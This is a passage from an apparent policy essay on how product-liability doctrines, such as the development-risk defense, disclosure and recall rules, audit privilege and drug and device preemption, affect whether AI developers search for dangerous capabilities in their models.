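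But AI companies compete hard rather than cooperating as this argument assumes, and one company's silence doesn't stop another from reporting a similar danger in its own model. Outsiders can also learn a lot from open-weight models such as gpt-oss, and from ordinary use of models that companies host themselves. The sole-access problem is therefore worst before release and for models that a company uses only internally.

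### What European companies said

Alaimo and colleagues wrote their study in 2004 for the Fondazione Rosselli, an Italian research institute that the European Commission had asked to examine how the defense affects innovation, insurance and consumers. They reviewed the law and economics, sent questionnaires to 291 companies, associations, insurers, governments and experts, interviewed 75 people by telephone, and held workshops in Milan and Brussels. Only 89 of the 291 replied in some form, including 24 of the 162 companies and producers' associations.

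They asked producers what they would do if the defense disappeared. The largest group, 36%, said they would spend more on safety research. Another 32% would try to buy insurance, 24% would stop or greatly reduce innovation, and 8% expected no significant change. These figures give some support to both sides, though more producers would do extra safety research than would cut back on innovation. But the percentages represent only about nine, eight, six and two replies. The producers were also predicting their own reaction to a rule most of them opposed, so they had some reason to stress the harm to innovation.

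On a scale from −2 to +2, producers strongly agreed (1.3 on average) that removing the defense would prevent innovation. They agreed much less (0.31) that firms are unable to advance the state of the art and so should not carry that burden. This suggests that many of them thought they could discover more than science already knew, which is the assumption behind *Beshada*.

The study also found almost no differences between countries. Finland, which had no such defense, ranked among Europe's most innovative economies. About 94% of producers took no special measures when they exported to countries without the defense, and insurers did not ask about those exports. This is evidence against the claim that removing the defense would be a disaster, but it doesn't show that removing it improves safety. Finland and Luxembourg are small markets, most large companies sell all over Europe, and hardly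 anyone has used the defense in court.

The study also does not measure how much companies search for unknown dangers. The closest evidence is a question about what companies had done because of the defense. Nearly half had told staff to keep up with the state of the art, and 27% had set up a formal procedure for exploring it. Keeping up with published knowledge is worthwhile, but it is different from looking for a danger that nobody has found.

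Alaimo and colleagues concluded that Europe should keep the defense, perhaps with compensation funds and more independent safety research. Stolker had earlier opposed it. He argued that fairness can't settle who should pay for an undiscoverable defect, since it seems unfair to charge either the producer or the victim, and that the loss should therefore fall on whoever can best insure against it. He cited estimates by a European insurers' committee that drug companies could buy cover for between 0.05% and 0.6% of sales. But those estimates assumed a cap on liability, and the insurers whom Alaimo and colleagues consulted 14 years later said that they could not assess such risks and would refuse to cover them in high-risk industries. Insurers would find it at least as hard to price the undiscovered abilities of next year's AI models.

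### What "state of knowledge" could mean for an AI model

A court applying the defense to an AI model would need to separate knowledge of methods for uncovering capabilities from knowledge of what those methods reveal in a particular model. The methods include giving a model more tools, letting it work for longer, and training away its refusals, and much of this knowledge is public. The findings may be known only to the developer, or to no one. If "state of knowledge" means methods, a developer can't benefit from failing to use them, but if it means findings, a developer that searches less has a stronger defense.

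The text of both Directives favors the first reading, because the test is whether knowledge made it possible to discover the defect, and a method can make discovery possible before anybody has used it. The German jurist Hans Taschner would refuse the defense wherever the tools for discovering the defect existed. Alaimo and colleagues find this too harsh and give the example of thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. Scientists could already test drugs on pregnant animals when it went on sale, but nobody would have thought to try the species in which the harm later showed up.

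Taschner's reading would give AI developers very little protection. If a user can elicit a dangerous ability with the right request, the developer could have tried the same request before release. The computer worm from the first section is a clear case, since the criminal used software that already existed. On the milder reading, a court would ask whether anyone had reason to try that request with that software. The answer would depend on what researchers had published about similar models, and therefore on who had been able to study them.

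A duty to do reasonable testing, as in *Vassallo* and the *Restatement*, solves much of the problem. The court asks what a competent developer would have tested and found, whether or not anyone did the tests, so the developer can no longer lower its liability risk by not testing. Alaimo and colleagues suggested something similar for Europe. A company would remain strictly liable for defects that the state of the art could reveal. For other defects, it would have to show that it had done reasonable research into the risks and that releasing the product was not reckless. They wanted to limit this rule to large cases because courts would find such questions difficult.

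AI may make these defenses easier to judge in one respect. Pashman worried about experts speculating on what a scientist could have discovered decades earlier. A developer can keep an exact copy of the model it released, and an expert can later run the tests of that time on it. If a widely used test with a normal budget reveals the danger in most attempts, the developer will struggle to argue that it was undiscoverable. These tests must control for hindsight, because an expert who knows which request produced the harm can find it in minutes. They also can't show what better methods the industry would have had if it had spent more on research earlier, which was the other half of Pashman's concern.

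Such a test is possible only if the developer has kept the model and the victim's experts can use it. If the victim has to prove that the danger was discoverable, a developer gains an advantage by deleting the model or refusing access. If the developer has to prove that the danger was not discoverable, as in *Feldman* and under both European Directives, it needs the model and some record of serious testing.

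## When finding a danger costs the developer more than missing it

Test records can help a developer show that a danger was undiscoverable, but if the tests found the danger, the records become evidence against the developer. A finding therefore adds legal liability to what the developer spends on the search and any safeguards. Legal scholars who study toxic chemicals have argued since at least the 1990s that this liability leads companies to avoid learning about their products. That decade, US regulators and more than 20 states tried to solve a similar problem by protecting factories that check themselves for violations, so there is some evidence on whether protection works.

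### The legal effects of a finding

Suppose a developer discovers a few months after release that its model can write a working computer worm. In states with a duty to warn of dangers discovered after sale, such as Massachusetts since *Vassallo*, it has to tell its customers. Withdrawing the model may not end its legal trouble, because victims can still sue over what happened before the withdrawal. Ben-Shahar (2005), in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, points out that judge-made law imposes no duty to recall, so a manufacturer can't clear itself by fulfilling one.

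If a developer finds a danger and does nothing, a jury that might have forgiven an oversight may see a deliberate choice and add punitive damages. The developer could also lose a safe harbor that excludes recklessness, which usually means going ahead despite knowing of a serious risk. Plaintiffs will struggle to prove recklessness against a company that never looked for the danger, but a test report showing that the company found it makes the proof much easier.

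People who sue a developer can usually get its test reports, because each side in an American lawsuit can demand the other's relevant documents, including test logs, emails and chat messages. Having lawyers supervise the testing may keep their advice confidential, but it can't make the underlying facts secret.

These consequences matter less to a developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes anyway. In the running example, a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and search is worth $20.5 million to a strictly liable developer that can pay in full. The extra punishment for having known about the danger would have to average $410 million per dangerous model to cancel that value.

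The result can reverse if ignorance helps the developer escape liability, as it did with the development-risk defense. If victims have a one-in-ten chance of proving their case without the developer's records, but always win with them, the developer is again $2 million worse off if it searches.

### Keeping bad news from customers

A company that has to publish its findings can also lose sales when it finds a danger. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models whether a duty to disclose makes companies test less. In the model, a company can pay to learn how much its product harms buyers. Customers can't observe the harm or tell whether a silent company has tested. The analysis starts with companies that are not liable for harm, so customers bear it and will pay less for a product they believe is dangerous.

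Write *π*(*h*) for the company's profit when customers believe the expected harm per unit is *h*, and E for an average over the possible levels of harm. If the company must publish whatever it learns, the value of the information is

E[*π*(*h*)] − *π*(E[*h*]),

the average profit when everybody knows the risk minus the profit when everybody assumes the average risk. If disclosure is voluntary, the company publishes good news and keeps quiet about bad news. The value is then

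E[max(*π*(*h*), *π*(*n*))] − *π*(*n*),

where *n* is the average harm that customers expect from a company that has published nothing.

Suppose 10 million people value a product at amounts spread evenly between nothing and $10. The product costs nothing to make, and it is equally likely to be safe for every buyer or to do each of them $4 of harm. If everybody knows it is safe, the company charges $5 and earns $25 million. If everybody knows it is harmful, the company charges $3 and earns $9 million. If nobody knows, the company charges $4 and earns $16 million. Under mandatory disclosure, a company that tests earns $17 million on average, so the test is worth $1 million to it. Polinsky and Shavell prove that, with demand of this shape, information is worth exactly twice as much to society, so the test's social value is $2 million.

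Now suppose that disclosure is voluntary and two-thirds of such companies test. Some silent companies never tested and others are hiding bad results, and customers correctly estimate their average harm at $3. A silent company earns $12.25 million. One that tests earns $25 million if the news is good and $12.25 million if it is bad, or about $18.6 million on average, so the test is now worth about $6.4 million. Being able to hide bad results makes testing more valuable because a company with bad news earns more than it would if it had to publish, and a company that hasn't tested earns less, since customers suspect it of hiding something.

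Either rule can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure gets bad news to customers and stops them from wrongly suspecting companies that haven't tested. Voluntary disclosure leads more companies to test, and some publish good news that would otherwise be unknown. In the example, a company under mandatory disclosure would refuse a test that costs $1.5 million, although society would gain from it. Under voluntary disclosure, it would pay for one that costs $5 million, which is more than the test could be worth to anybody else. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition for when each rule is better. If regulators knew enough to control testing perfectly, the best policy would be to require both tests and disclosure, but they don't. US rules, for instance, require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

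The same conclusions hold under negligence because, in the model, companies take proper care and so avoid paying for harm. Under strict liability, the two disclosure rules have the same effect. Customers know the company will compensate them, so they are willing to pay the same price whatever the risk, and the company has no reason to hide anything. It still gains from testing, because knowing its future liability helps it set the right price.

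The model leaves out two things that matter for AI. It assumes that everyone harmed is a customer, but a computer worm mostly harms people who aren't. Customers who face no danger themselves may keep buying after bad news, so without liability a developer has little commercial reason to test for such a danger under either rule. The result for strict liability also assumes that victims collect in full whether or not the company discloses the danger. If an announcement prompts them to sue, the company again benefits from staying silent.

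### Recalls that bring lawsuits

In Ben-Shahar's model, a manufacturer privately receives a hint that a product it has been selling may cause an injury. The injury can also have other causes, as when someone taking a painkiller has a heart attack. If the manufacturer keeps selling, courts eventually make it pay only for injuries that the product caused. If it recalls the product, the public takes this as a confession, and every past user with the injury sues and wins.

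Let *V* be the value of continued sales, *q* the chance that the product is harmful, and *H* the total cost of such injuries among future users if it is. The product is responsible for a share *r* of those injuries, and past sales are *a* times as large as the sales still to come. A recall is best for society if *V* is less than *rqH*. The manufacturer, however, recalls only if *V* is less than

[*r* − *a*(1 − *r*)] × *qH*.

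The expression in brackets is smaller than *r* whenever some injuries have other causes, so the manufacturer recalls too rarely. The shortfall grows with past sales, because a recall then brings in more old claims.

Suppose continued sales are worth $100 million to a manufacturer, the chance of harm is 50%, and the injuries would cost $300 million, of which the product would be responsible for 80%. Continued sales would then cause $120 million of expected harm, so the manufacturer should recall. But if past sales equal future sales, it expects to pay $240 million in damages if it keeps selling and $150 million if it recalls. Because continued sales also bring in $100 million, it is $10 million better off if it keeps selling.

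The manufacturer also has less incentive to do research. A study that settled whether the product was harmful would be worth $50 million to society, because it could save a safe product from an unnecessary recall, but only $40 million to this manufacturer. Its value to the manufacturer would fall to $10 million if past sales were twice as large as future sales, and to nothing if they were three times as large, because the manufacturer would then keep selling even if it knew the product was harmful. Ben-Shahar therefore disputes the view in *Beshada* that liability for undiscovered hazards encourages safety research. Heavier liability after a recall would make matters worse, and he proposes reducing it.

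His most striking example is Baycol, a cholesterol drug that Bayer recalled in 2001. According to Ben-Shahar, nobody had sued before the recall, even though the label already warned of the risk, but nearly 15,000 suits followed within a year. These figures are good evidence that recalls attract lawsuits. They don't show that Bayer delayed, and some plaintiffs may have learned only through the recall that they had valid claims. The model also assumes that courts can never discover what the manufacturer knew. In the numerical example, an expected penalty of just over $10 million for continuing to sell after the first hint of danger would be enough to bring about the recall. But such a penalty would also give companies a reason to avoid getting hints.

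Unlike Bayer, a developer that runs an AI model on its own computers can add a safeguard or replace the model without explaining why, since companies update and retire models all the time. This lets it remove the danger without appearing to admit fault, but its competitors don't learn about a danger their own models may share. The developer of an open-weight model is in a worse position than a drug maker because it can't retrieve the copies, so an announcement prevents less future harm and may still invite claims over past harm.

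### Wagner on chosen ignorance

In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), the law professor Wendy Wagner argues that makers of toxic products respond to the law by not testing at all. She is concerned with cases where someone develops cancer or another disease decades after exposure to a chemical. To sue, the victim needs scientific research showing that the chemical can cause that disease. The manufacturer is usually best placed to do this research, and if it doesn't, probably nobody will. Wagner calls the resulting protection from lawsuits "immunity for ignorance". She says a company that does test faces a "penalty for knowledge", because it may supply the evidence that plaintiffs were missing, and no court can promise in advance to treat its testing as good enough.

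Wagner separates questions that science can't answer from questions that nobody has paid to answer. Ethics usually forbids testing poisons on people, so some doubt will always remain about whether a result in mice applies to humans. But a basic laboratory screen could show whether a chemical is likely to be a serious hazard. Courts make the victim bear both kinds of uncertainty. She thinks the manufacturer should bear the second kind.

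Her main evidence is how little testing companies had done. A 1984 study by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, found no toxicity information for about 80% of 48,523 chemicals in commerce that were not subject to special regulation. None of the rest had enough for a full health assessment. Testing for cancer and birth defects cost between $300,000 and $700,000 per chemical in 1982, so a large manufacturer could have afforded it for a major product. Yet companies had tested chemicals with annual production above a million pounds no more often than the others. If fear of lawsuits drove research, one would expect companies to have tested the most widely used chemicals more.

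The figures don't prove that liability law caused the gap, and Wagner holds it only partly responsible. Customers tend to assume that products are safe, so testing does little for sales. If one company proves a chemical safe, its competitors benefit without paying for the tests. She also cites a study of nine companies in which Eads and Reuter observed that divided responsibilities could lead managers to assume someone else had done the safety tests. Any of these could explain why research is missing even if no company chose to avoid knowledge. The 1984 study also found no toxicity information for 25% of drug ingredients and 38% of pesticide ingredients, much lower shares than for ordinary chemicals. Regulators generally require tests before companies can sell drugs and pesticides, which suggests that a duty to test leads to more testing than the threat of a lawsuit does.

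Wagner's argument also weakens the case for using strict liability as a benchmark. Shavell concludes that a strictly liable company gathers the right amount of information. Wagner objects that this result mistakenly assumes plaintiffs can get evidence of harm from a source other than the company. Under strict liability, plaintiffs don't have to prove carelessness, but they must still prove that the product hurt them.

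Wagner (2004) later argued that companies with a lot at stake also spend money on discrediting public research into their activities. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2024) adds that many corporations have delayed or reduced their liability by controlling the research that plaintiffs depend on. In *Deciphering the Chemical Soup*, Lin (2010) proposes treating the failure to test a chemical as a public nuisance, a wrong against the community, so that a court could order tests before anyone had proved an injury.

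The comparison with AI depends on the type of harm. Wagner concedes that immunity for ignorance may not apply when harm appears immediately or when a rare disease can be traced to a single product. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network, the hospital will notice within days or weeks and may be able to identify the model from its logs. Even if the developer never tested for this, an expert can test a preserved copy of the model for a tiny fraction of the cost of a long-term study of human health. Ignorance protects a developer much better if a criminal used a downloaded copy or if the model gave somebody advice in private, because victims may never connect the harm to the model.

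### Constructive knowledge and willful blindness

The law has two main ways to deal with a company that chooses not to know. One is constructive knowledge, which spares a plaintiff from proving a bad motive but still requires them to show which test a reasonable company would have run and what it would have found. In Wagner's cases, this helps only to prove fault. A judge can treat a manufacturer as knowing the result of an animal study it never did, but the plaintiff still needs actual research to prove that the chemical caused the disease.

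Constructive knowledge, the idea that a company should have known, may also not be enough where a law requires more than carelessness. Punitive damages and recklessness exclusions, for example, usually depend on what the company actually knew. A second doctrine, willful blindness, treats a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if they knew it. The US Supreme Court set out the test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case.

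A Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech bought one of SEB's fryers and copied everything but its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any American patents, but didn't tell him that it had copied the design. He missed SEB's patent. The subsidiary was liable for leading other companies to infringe only if it knew that they were infringing. The Court held that willful blindness could take the place of knowledge, and that a jury could find willful blindness on this evidence. A defendant is willfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately acts to avoid learning of it. The Court rejected a looser test that would have covered deliberate indifference to a known risk.

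Most developers that skip a search would not meet this legal test. A 5% chance that a model is dangerous is well worth investigating when the possible harm is $500 million, but it is not a high probability. Declining to pay for another month of testing may also not count as a deliberate action to avoid knowledge. The plaintiff would have a much stronger case if a safety researcher had warned that the model could probably write worms and a manager had then canceled the test or told staff not to record the result.

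Proof of willful blindness comes mainly from internal messages, so the doctrine gives cautious lawyers a reason to discourage staff from writing down their suspicions about dangers. It also doesn't cover companies in which everyone honestly assumed that somebody else had done the test. Recklessness is easier to prove because the defendant need only have known of a substantial and unjustified risk. A safe harbor that excludes recklessness would therefore protect fewer developers that avoided looking for dangers than one that excludes only actual knowledge and willful blindness.

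### What happened when factories could audit themselves

American environmental law offers the closest test of whether protecting findings leads companies to look for more of them. In an environmental audit, a company checks whether one of its plants complies with the rules on air, water and waste. In the 1990s, companies complained that regulators and plaintiffs could use the results against them.

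The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) responded in 1995 with its Audit Policy. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford 2007) lists nine conditions for full relief. Among other things, a plant must find the violation through an audit or similar system that the law didn't already require, report it within 21 days (10 in the original version), and normally fix it within 60. It must not have committed much the same violation in the past three years, and the violation must not have caused serious harm. If the plant meets all nine conditions, EPA waives the punitive part of the fine, but the plant must still pay back whatever it saved by breaking the rule. If it found the violation less systematically, EPA waives 75% of the punitive part.

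Many states went further by passing audit privilege or immunity laws. Privilege laws keep audit documents from regulators or the public and out of court. Immunity laws cancel fines for violations that a company finds through an audit and reports. EPA opposed both because it thought they would hide information from the public and weaken enforcement.

In 1998 the National Conference of State Legislatures published a survey of environmental managers at 988 manufacturing plants. Stoner and Miller (1999) report the results in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*.

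| State's approach | Plants auditing four years earlier | Plants auditing at the time of the survey | Auditing plants that had ever disclosed a violation found in an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege or immunity law | 74% | 78% | 28% |
| Audit policy only | 76% | 82% | 29% |
| Neither | 73% | 80% | 29% |

Auditing grew slightly more in states without protection, though the differences were not statistically significant. If the three groups were about the same size, the margin of error on a difference between two of them was roughly six percentage points, so the survey could have missed a small increase in auditing, but probably not a large one. In the states with audit laws, 62% of the managers who knew about the law said it had made no difference to their company's audit program.

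Stoner and Miller worked for EPA, which opposed these laws and had paid for the survey but did not design it or carry it out. Only 41% of the plants responded, which is a more serious weakness because managers who were proud of their audits may have been more willing to answer.

Khanna and Widyawati (2011), in *Fostering Regulatory Compliance*, reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They studied plants belonging to companies in the S&P 500 stock index and modeled the decision to audit and compliance with the Clean Air Act together, since unmeasured qualities could affect both. Privilege and immunity laws had no statistically significant effect on whether companies audited. Past inspections and a greater threat of liability for contaminated sites made audits more likely. Plants that audited complied more often, but privilege laws were associated with lower compliance.

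*Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) compared industries across states from 1989 to 2003 and found more support for protection. Privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, which Guerrero and Innes attribute to more auditing, while sweeping immunity increased it by weakening the incentive to prevent pollution. This conflicts with Khanna and Widyawati's result on privilege, perhaps because Guerrero and Innes measured pollution across whole industries, while Khanna and Widyawati measured whether individual plants obeyed air rules. Both studies give reason to doubt that stronger protection is always better.

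Researchers have trouble observing audits directly because companies generally don't have to report them, but in Michigan a plant must announce an audit in advance to qualify for immunity. In *Firm Decision-making Structure and Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, Evans, Liu and Stafford (2012) note that their earlier study of Michigan's hazardous waste producers found no significant long-term effect of audits on compliance. They also show that the estimated effect depends on whether the analysis accounts for how companies divide decisions between headquarters and plants.

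### Why inspections mattered more than protection

In *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, Stafford (2005) models an audit as worthwhile for a plant only if its cost plus the expected reduced fine is less than the fine the plant would expect without one. Suppose a plant has a 20% chance of an unnoticed violation, the full fine is $500,000, and the fine for a reported violation is $100,000. If inspectors would catch half of all violations, the plant expects to pay $50,000 in fines without an audit and $20,000 with one, so it will spend up to $30,000 on an audit. If inspectors would catch only a tenth, a plant that found a violation would expect to pay $50,000 if it kept quiet and $100,000 if it reported, so in Stafford's model it doesn't audit at all. Even if the state waived the whole fine for reported violations, the audit would be worth only $10,000.

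Companies' own answers fit this account. In the 1998 survey, 90% of auditing plants said that a very important reason for auditing was to find and fix violations before inspectors did. Among plants that did not audit despite being in states with audit laws, 47% said that a very important reason was fear that regulators would obtain the report and use it against them. The laws had evidently not reassured these plants, which may have been right to doubt the protection. *Scope of Privilege for Environmental Compliance Audits*, a summary by the law firm Adams and Reese, describes a 2021 case in which a company tried to use the Texas privilege law to withhold its emissions tests. The federal court ruled that the privilege did not apply there.

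Protection can also weaken the threat of inspection. In a 2005 study, Stafford followed about 9,500 large hazardous waste plants from 1992 to 2001. Inspections were less likely in states that offered privilege alone and in states with their own self-disclosure policies. She suggests that such policies may have substituted for inspections.

Her later study examined about 631,000 plants subject to hazardous waste rules, 325 of which had disclosed a violation to the EPA in 2001. She estimated that a disclosure cut a typical plant's chance of an inspection the following year from 1.87% to 0.04%, allowing for the possibility that plants expecting an inspection disclose more often. Across all plants, the average reduction was about four-fifths. Plants that had often been inspected in the past were also more likely to disclose.

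This reward makes sense if companies that disclose are more careful. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. In an earlier version, they had found strong evidence of fewer accidental toxic releases only among plants with clean records. Part of the improvement may reflect which companies chose to disclose. Stafford also cites Pfaff and Sanchirico, who found that over 90% of the violations disclosed under the Audit Policy concerned reporting and record-keeping. They suggested that some companies might disclose trivial violations to distract regulators from serious ones.

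Protection worked best when regulators combined it with a credible threat. Stoner and Miller describe how EPA wrote to 22 small steel mills in the Midwest in 1996, offering reduced penalties for disclosed violations and announcing inspections for the following year. Twelve disclosed violations. In Missouri, most rock-crushing companies had never run the emissions tests that the law required. EPA gave them three months to come forward. Forty-five companies reported violations at 70 plants, paid an average of about $20,000 each, and completed the missing tests. EPA then pursued companies that had not come forward and settled the last of these cases for about $400,000. Neither program had a comparison group, but Missouri is a rare case in which an offer of leniency led directly to new testing.

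### Environmental audits and searches of AI models

The most useful lesson for AI is that a developer has more reason to look for a danger if it believes somebody else will find it. For plants, that was a government inspector, while for AI models it might be AISI, METR, an independent researcher or a criminal trying to exploit the model. If outsiders are unlikely to find the danger or trace the harm, developers have little to gain from looking, even if they are promised leniency for reporting what they find.

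But an audit is much simpler than a search for latent dangerous capabilities. An auditor compares a plant with written rules and knows what a violation looks like. Nobody can write a complete list of what a new model might do, and a search can cost millions of dollars without establishing whether the model has dangerous capabilities. About three-quarters of the surveyed plants were already auditing before most of the state laws had time to work, so there wasn't much room for auditing to increase. The search for AI dangers may have more room to grow, so protection could have a larger effect on it.

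EPA can waive its own fines, but it can't waive the claims of people injured by a plant, and its policy excludes violations that cause serious harm. An AI developer worried about a catastrophic capability mostly fears those injury claims. Privilege laws are a closer comparison because they can keep documents out of civil suits, but a developer would need one that applied in every state and in federal court. Like EPA's policy, immunity for reporting AI incidents would leave developers open to injury claims if it covered only government penalties.

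In 2008 EPA made its offer more generous to companies that had recently bought a plant and wanted to correct violations that began under the previous owner. A new owner has less to fear from an investigation because it can look into past violations without documenting its own misconduct. An AI developer is in this position only if it acquires somebody else's model. If it finds a danger in a model that it built and released itself, that raises the question of why it didn't look sooner.

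## What happened when makers of drugs, devices and vaccines were shielded

Since 1986, Congress, state legislatures and the Supreme Court have each shielded some American makers of drugs, medical devices or vaccines from lawsuits. The shields began on known dates and covered some products but not others, so researchers can compare companies with and without protection. They have measured changes in prices, lawsuits, new products and reported injuries, but have done little to measure whether shielded companies looked less for unknown dangers, so most of the evidence on search is indirect. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also regulated all of these products, which makes it harder to tell what the threat of lawsuits contributed.

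### Michigan's defense for approved drugs

In 1995 Michigan passed an unusually broad shield that came close to a complete compliance defense. A drug maker was not liable for a drug's side effects if the FDA had approved the drug, and the drug and its label matched the approval when they left the company. The shield did not apply if the company bribed an official, or if it intentionally withheld or misrepresented information that FDA rules required and the agency would have refused or withdrawn approval had it received accurate information.

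A company that had never run a study had no results to withhold, as under the Texas rule in the Honda case. The exception was hard to use even against a company that did have bad results. In 2004 the federal appeals court that covers Michigan ruled that patients could use the exception only if the FDA, which depended on the company for its information, had itself found that the company deceived it. Another appeals court disagreed in 2006, and the Supreme Court split evenly in 2008, which left the question open.

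Michigan repealed the defense in 2023, effective February 2024. Comparing drug trials before and after the defense began or ended would be a weak test of a shield's effect, because a drug maker runs one set of trials for the whole country and Michigan has about 3% of the US population. If a search would save a company $20.5 million in liability, spread across the states in proportion to population, Michigan's defense would reduce the search's value by only about $0.6 million. A study of Michigan's defense could easily find no effect on drug trials even if a national shield would have a large one.

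Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues (2014), in *Unintended Consequences of Products Liability*, used insurance records on 1,227 drugs from 1997 to 2007 to study state caps on punitive damages, which mainly protect drug companies. In states where doctors also faced large awards, prescriptions were over 20% higher without a cap than with one, even though greater liability for drug companies might be expected to reduce prescribing.

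Helland and colleagues attribute this to how plaintiffs' lawyers treat doctors. A doctor was a co-defendant in 56% of the drug trials they reviewed. Lawyers often let the doctor off lightly in return for testimony against the company. That testimony is worth more when the company may have to pay punitive damages, so heavier liability for the company works like insurance for the doctor. They assume in their model that one state's law barely changes a national company's precautions. A developer that sells the same AI model everywhere would probably respond just as weakly to one state's safe harbor.

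### High-risk devices after Riegel

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, need premarket approval, usually based on clinical trials. The maker of a Class II device normally has to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Most Class I devices need no review. In a survey of mostly young companies, premarket approval cost an average of $75 million and the Class II process an average of $24 million.

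In 1996 a Medtronic catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery while his doctor was trying to open a blockage. The Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 in 2008 that federal law preempted, or overrode, his state-law claims because the FDA had given the catheter premarket approval. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, the ruling blocks claims of negligent design, labeling and testing, among others, where state law would demand more than the FDA did. A patient can therefore no longer win by arguing that a reasonable company would have run a trial that the FDA did not require. Patients can still sue a company for breaking a state rule that matches the FDA's requirements.

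*Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) found that approvals in high-risk product categories rose after the ruling compared with those in low-risk categories. Doctors also changed how they treated patients, which suggests that some liability had moved from manufacturers to them. Approval counts alone can't show whether the extra approvals were for useful devices that fear of lawsuits had kept off the market or for devices that companies would have studied for longer if patients could sue.

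Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. After *Riegel* in 2008, lawsuits over devices with premarket approval fell compared with lawsuits over the riskiest Class II devices, so the shield protected companies. They also found that devices introduced during or after a wave of lawsuits had fewer reports of death and injury than the same company's earlier devices of that type. They had no data on how many patients used each device, so fewer reports may simply mean fewer users. They did not test whether injuries rose after *Riegel*.

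They also found a drawback of liability. Litigation over a type of device lasted about seven years on average, and during that time the company being sued was about 40% less likely in any given year to apply to sell a new device of that type. This may be partly because plaintiffs can use a redesign as evidence that the old device was defective, much as they can use a recall in Ben-Shahar's model.

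Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied the opposite change, in which companies lost a compliance defense. In the 1990s, courts often protected makers of Class II devices because the FDA had cleared them. When the FDA moved a type of device to Class I, its makers no longer needed clearance but also lost this protection. The agency chose many of these types using an undisclosed cutoff for past injury reports, so companies could not easily predict the change. Serious adverse events then fell compared with similar devices whose class stayed the same. In slides for an earlier version, Rogers put the fall in severe events at 25%.

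Two further results suggest that liability was responsible. Larger companies accounted for most of the improvement, as one would expect if small ones could escape a large judgment through bankruptcy. Rogers also found no detectable change in safety when the FDA reclassified another group of devices after the compliance defense was gone.

This is good evidence that a compliance defense can make companies less careful, but weaker evidence that it makes them search less. The devices were mature products, such as ventilator tubing, and engineers largely understood how they failed, so a company could make them safer without discovering anything new. Rogers argues that early in a technology's life, unknown ways of failing make it hard to direct safety work, and testing before sale reveals more than it does later. Frontier AI is much closer to that early stage.

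Liability can also fall on a company badly placed to look for the danger. After a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied one of the materials. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that the increased risk to suppliers greatly reduced innovation in medical implants without affecting the suppliers' own patenting. Large suppliers had withdrawn from the market because they earned little from implants compared with what a lawsuit could cost, and leaving was cheaper than studying what their plastics did inside a patient.

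### Brand-name and generic drugs

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to shield the makers of brand-name drugs. Diana Levine, a musician, lost an arm to gangrene after a clinic injected the nausea drug Phenergan into a vein and some of it entered an artery. A Vermont jury found the label's warning inadequate. Wyeth argued that the FDA's approval of the label blocked the suit. The Court disagreed, 6 to 3, because federal rules let a manufacturer strengthen a warning without waiting for permission. Justice Stevens wrote that lawsuits uncover unknown drug hazards, and that manufacturers know more about their drugs than the FDA does, especially after sales begin.

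Two years later, in *PLIVA v. Mensing*, the Court ruled 5 to 4 that patients could not sue generic makers for inadequate warnings. A generic drug must carry the same label as the brand-name version, so its maker could not have added a warning on its own. Whether patients who had the same side effect from the same drug could sue now depended on which company had made their pills.

Patients tried to get around *Mensing* by arguing that a generic maker could have tested the drug and told the FDA what it found. Bexis (2025), a blogger who writes from the industry's side, quotes a 2013 appeals court decision that rejected this argument. The court accepted that tests and reports could have alerted the FDA to the need for a stronger warning, but held that state tort law did not require generic makers to contact the agency. Generic makers therefore have very little legal reason to look for new side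 effects, although generics fill about nine in ten American prescriptions. In 2013 the FDA proposed letting generic makers update their own labels, but withdrew the proposal in 2018.

The brand-name company may still have a reason to look for side effects. California's highest court ruled in 2017 that a brand-name company can be liable to patients who took a generic copy if its label misled their doctors. Massachusetts allows such claims only for recklessness. Most states allow none, so once generics have taken over a market, often no company pays for harm from an undiscovered side effect.

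Comparing how many safety studies brand-name and generic drug makers run would come close to measuring how much they search for hidden risks, but the result would be hard to interpret. Brand-name makers also run trials to find new uses for a drug, and they do most of their research while they still have a patent. Generic makers sell at low margins and would probably do little research even if patients could sue them.

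### Vaccines and the compensation fund

By the mid-1980s, lawsuits threatened the supply of childhood vaccines. Most were over DTP, which protects against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Parents blamed its whooping cough component for convulsions and other neurological illness. *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2010) reports that people suing vaccine makers between 1980 and 1986 sought a total of $3.6 billion. DTP had once cost almost the same as DT, which lacks the whooping cough component. By 1986, the price difference between the two vaccines made up nearly 96% of DTP's price, and Philipson and colleagues attribute that difference to liability.

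Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986, and its compensation program began in October 1988. Before suing the manufacturer, an injured person must file a claim against a public fund, funded by a tax on each dose. If the injury is on an official list and appeared within a set time, the program presumes that the vaccine caused it. A claimant who rejects the decision can still sue, but only on limited grounds.

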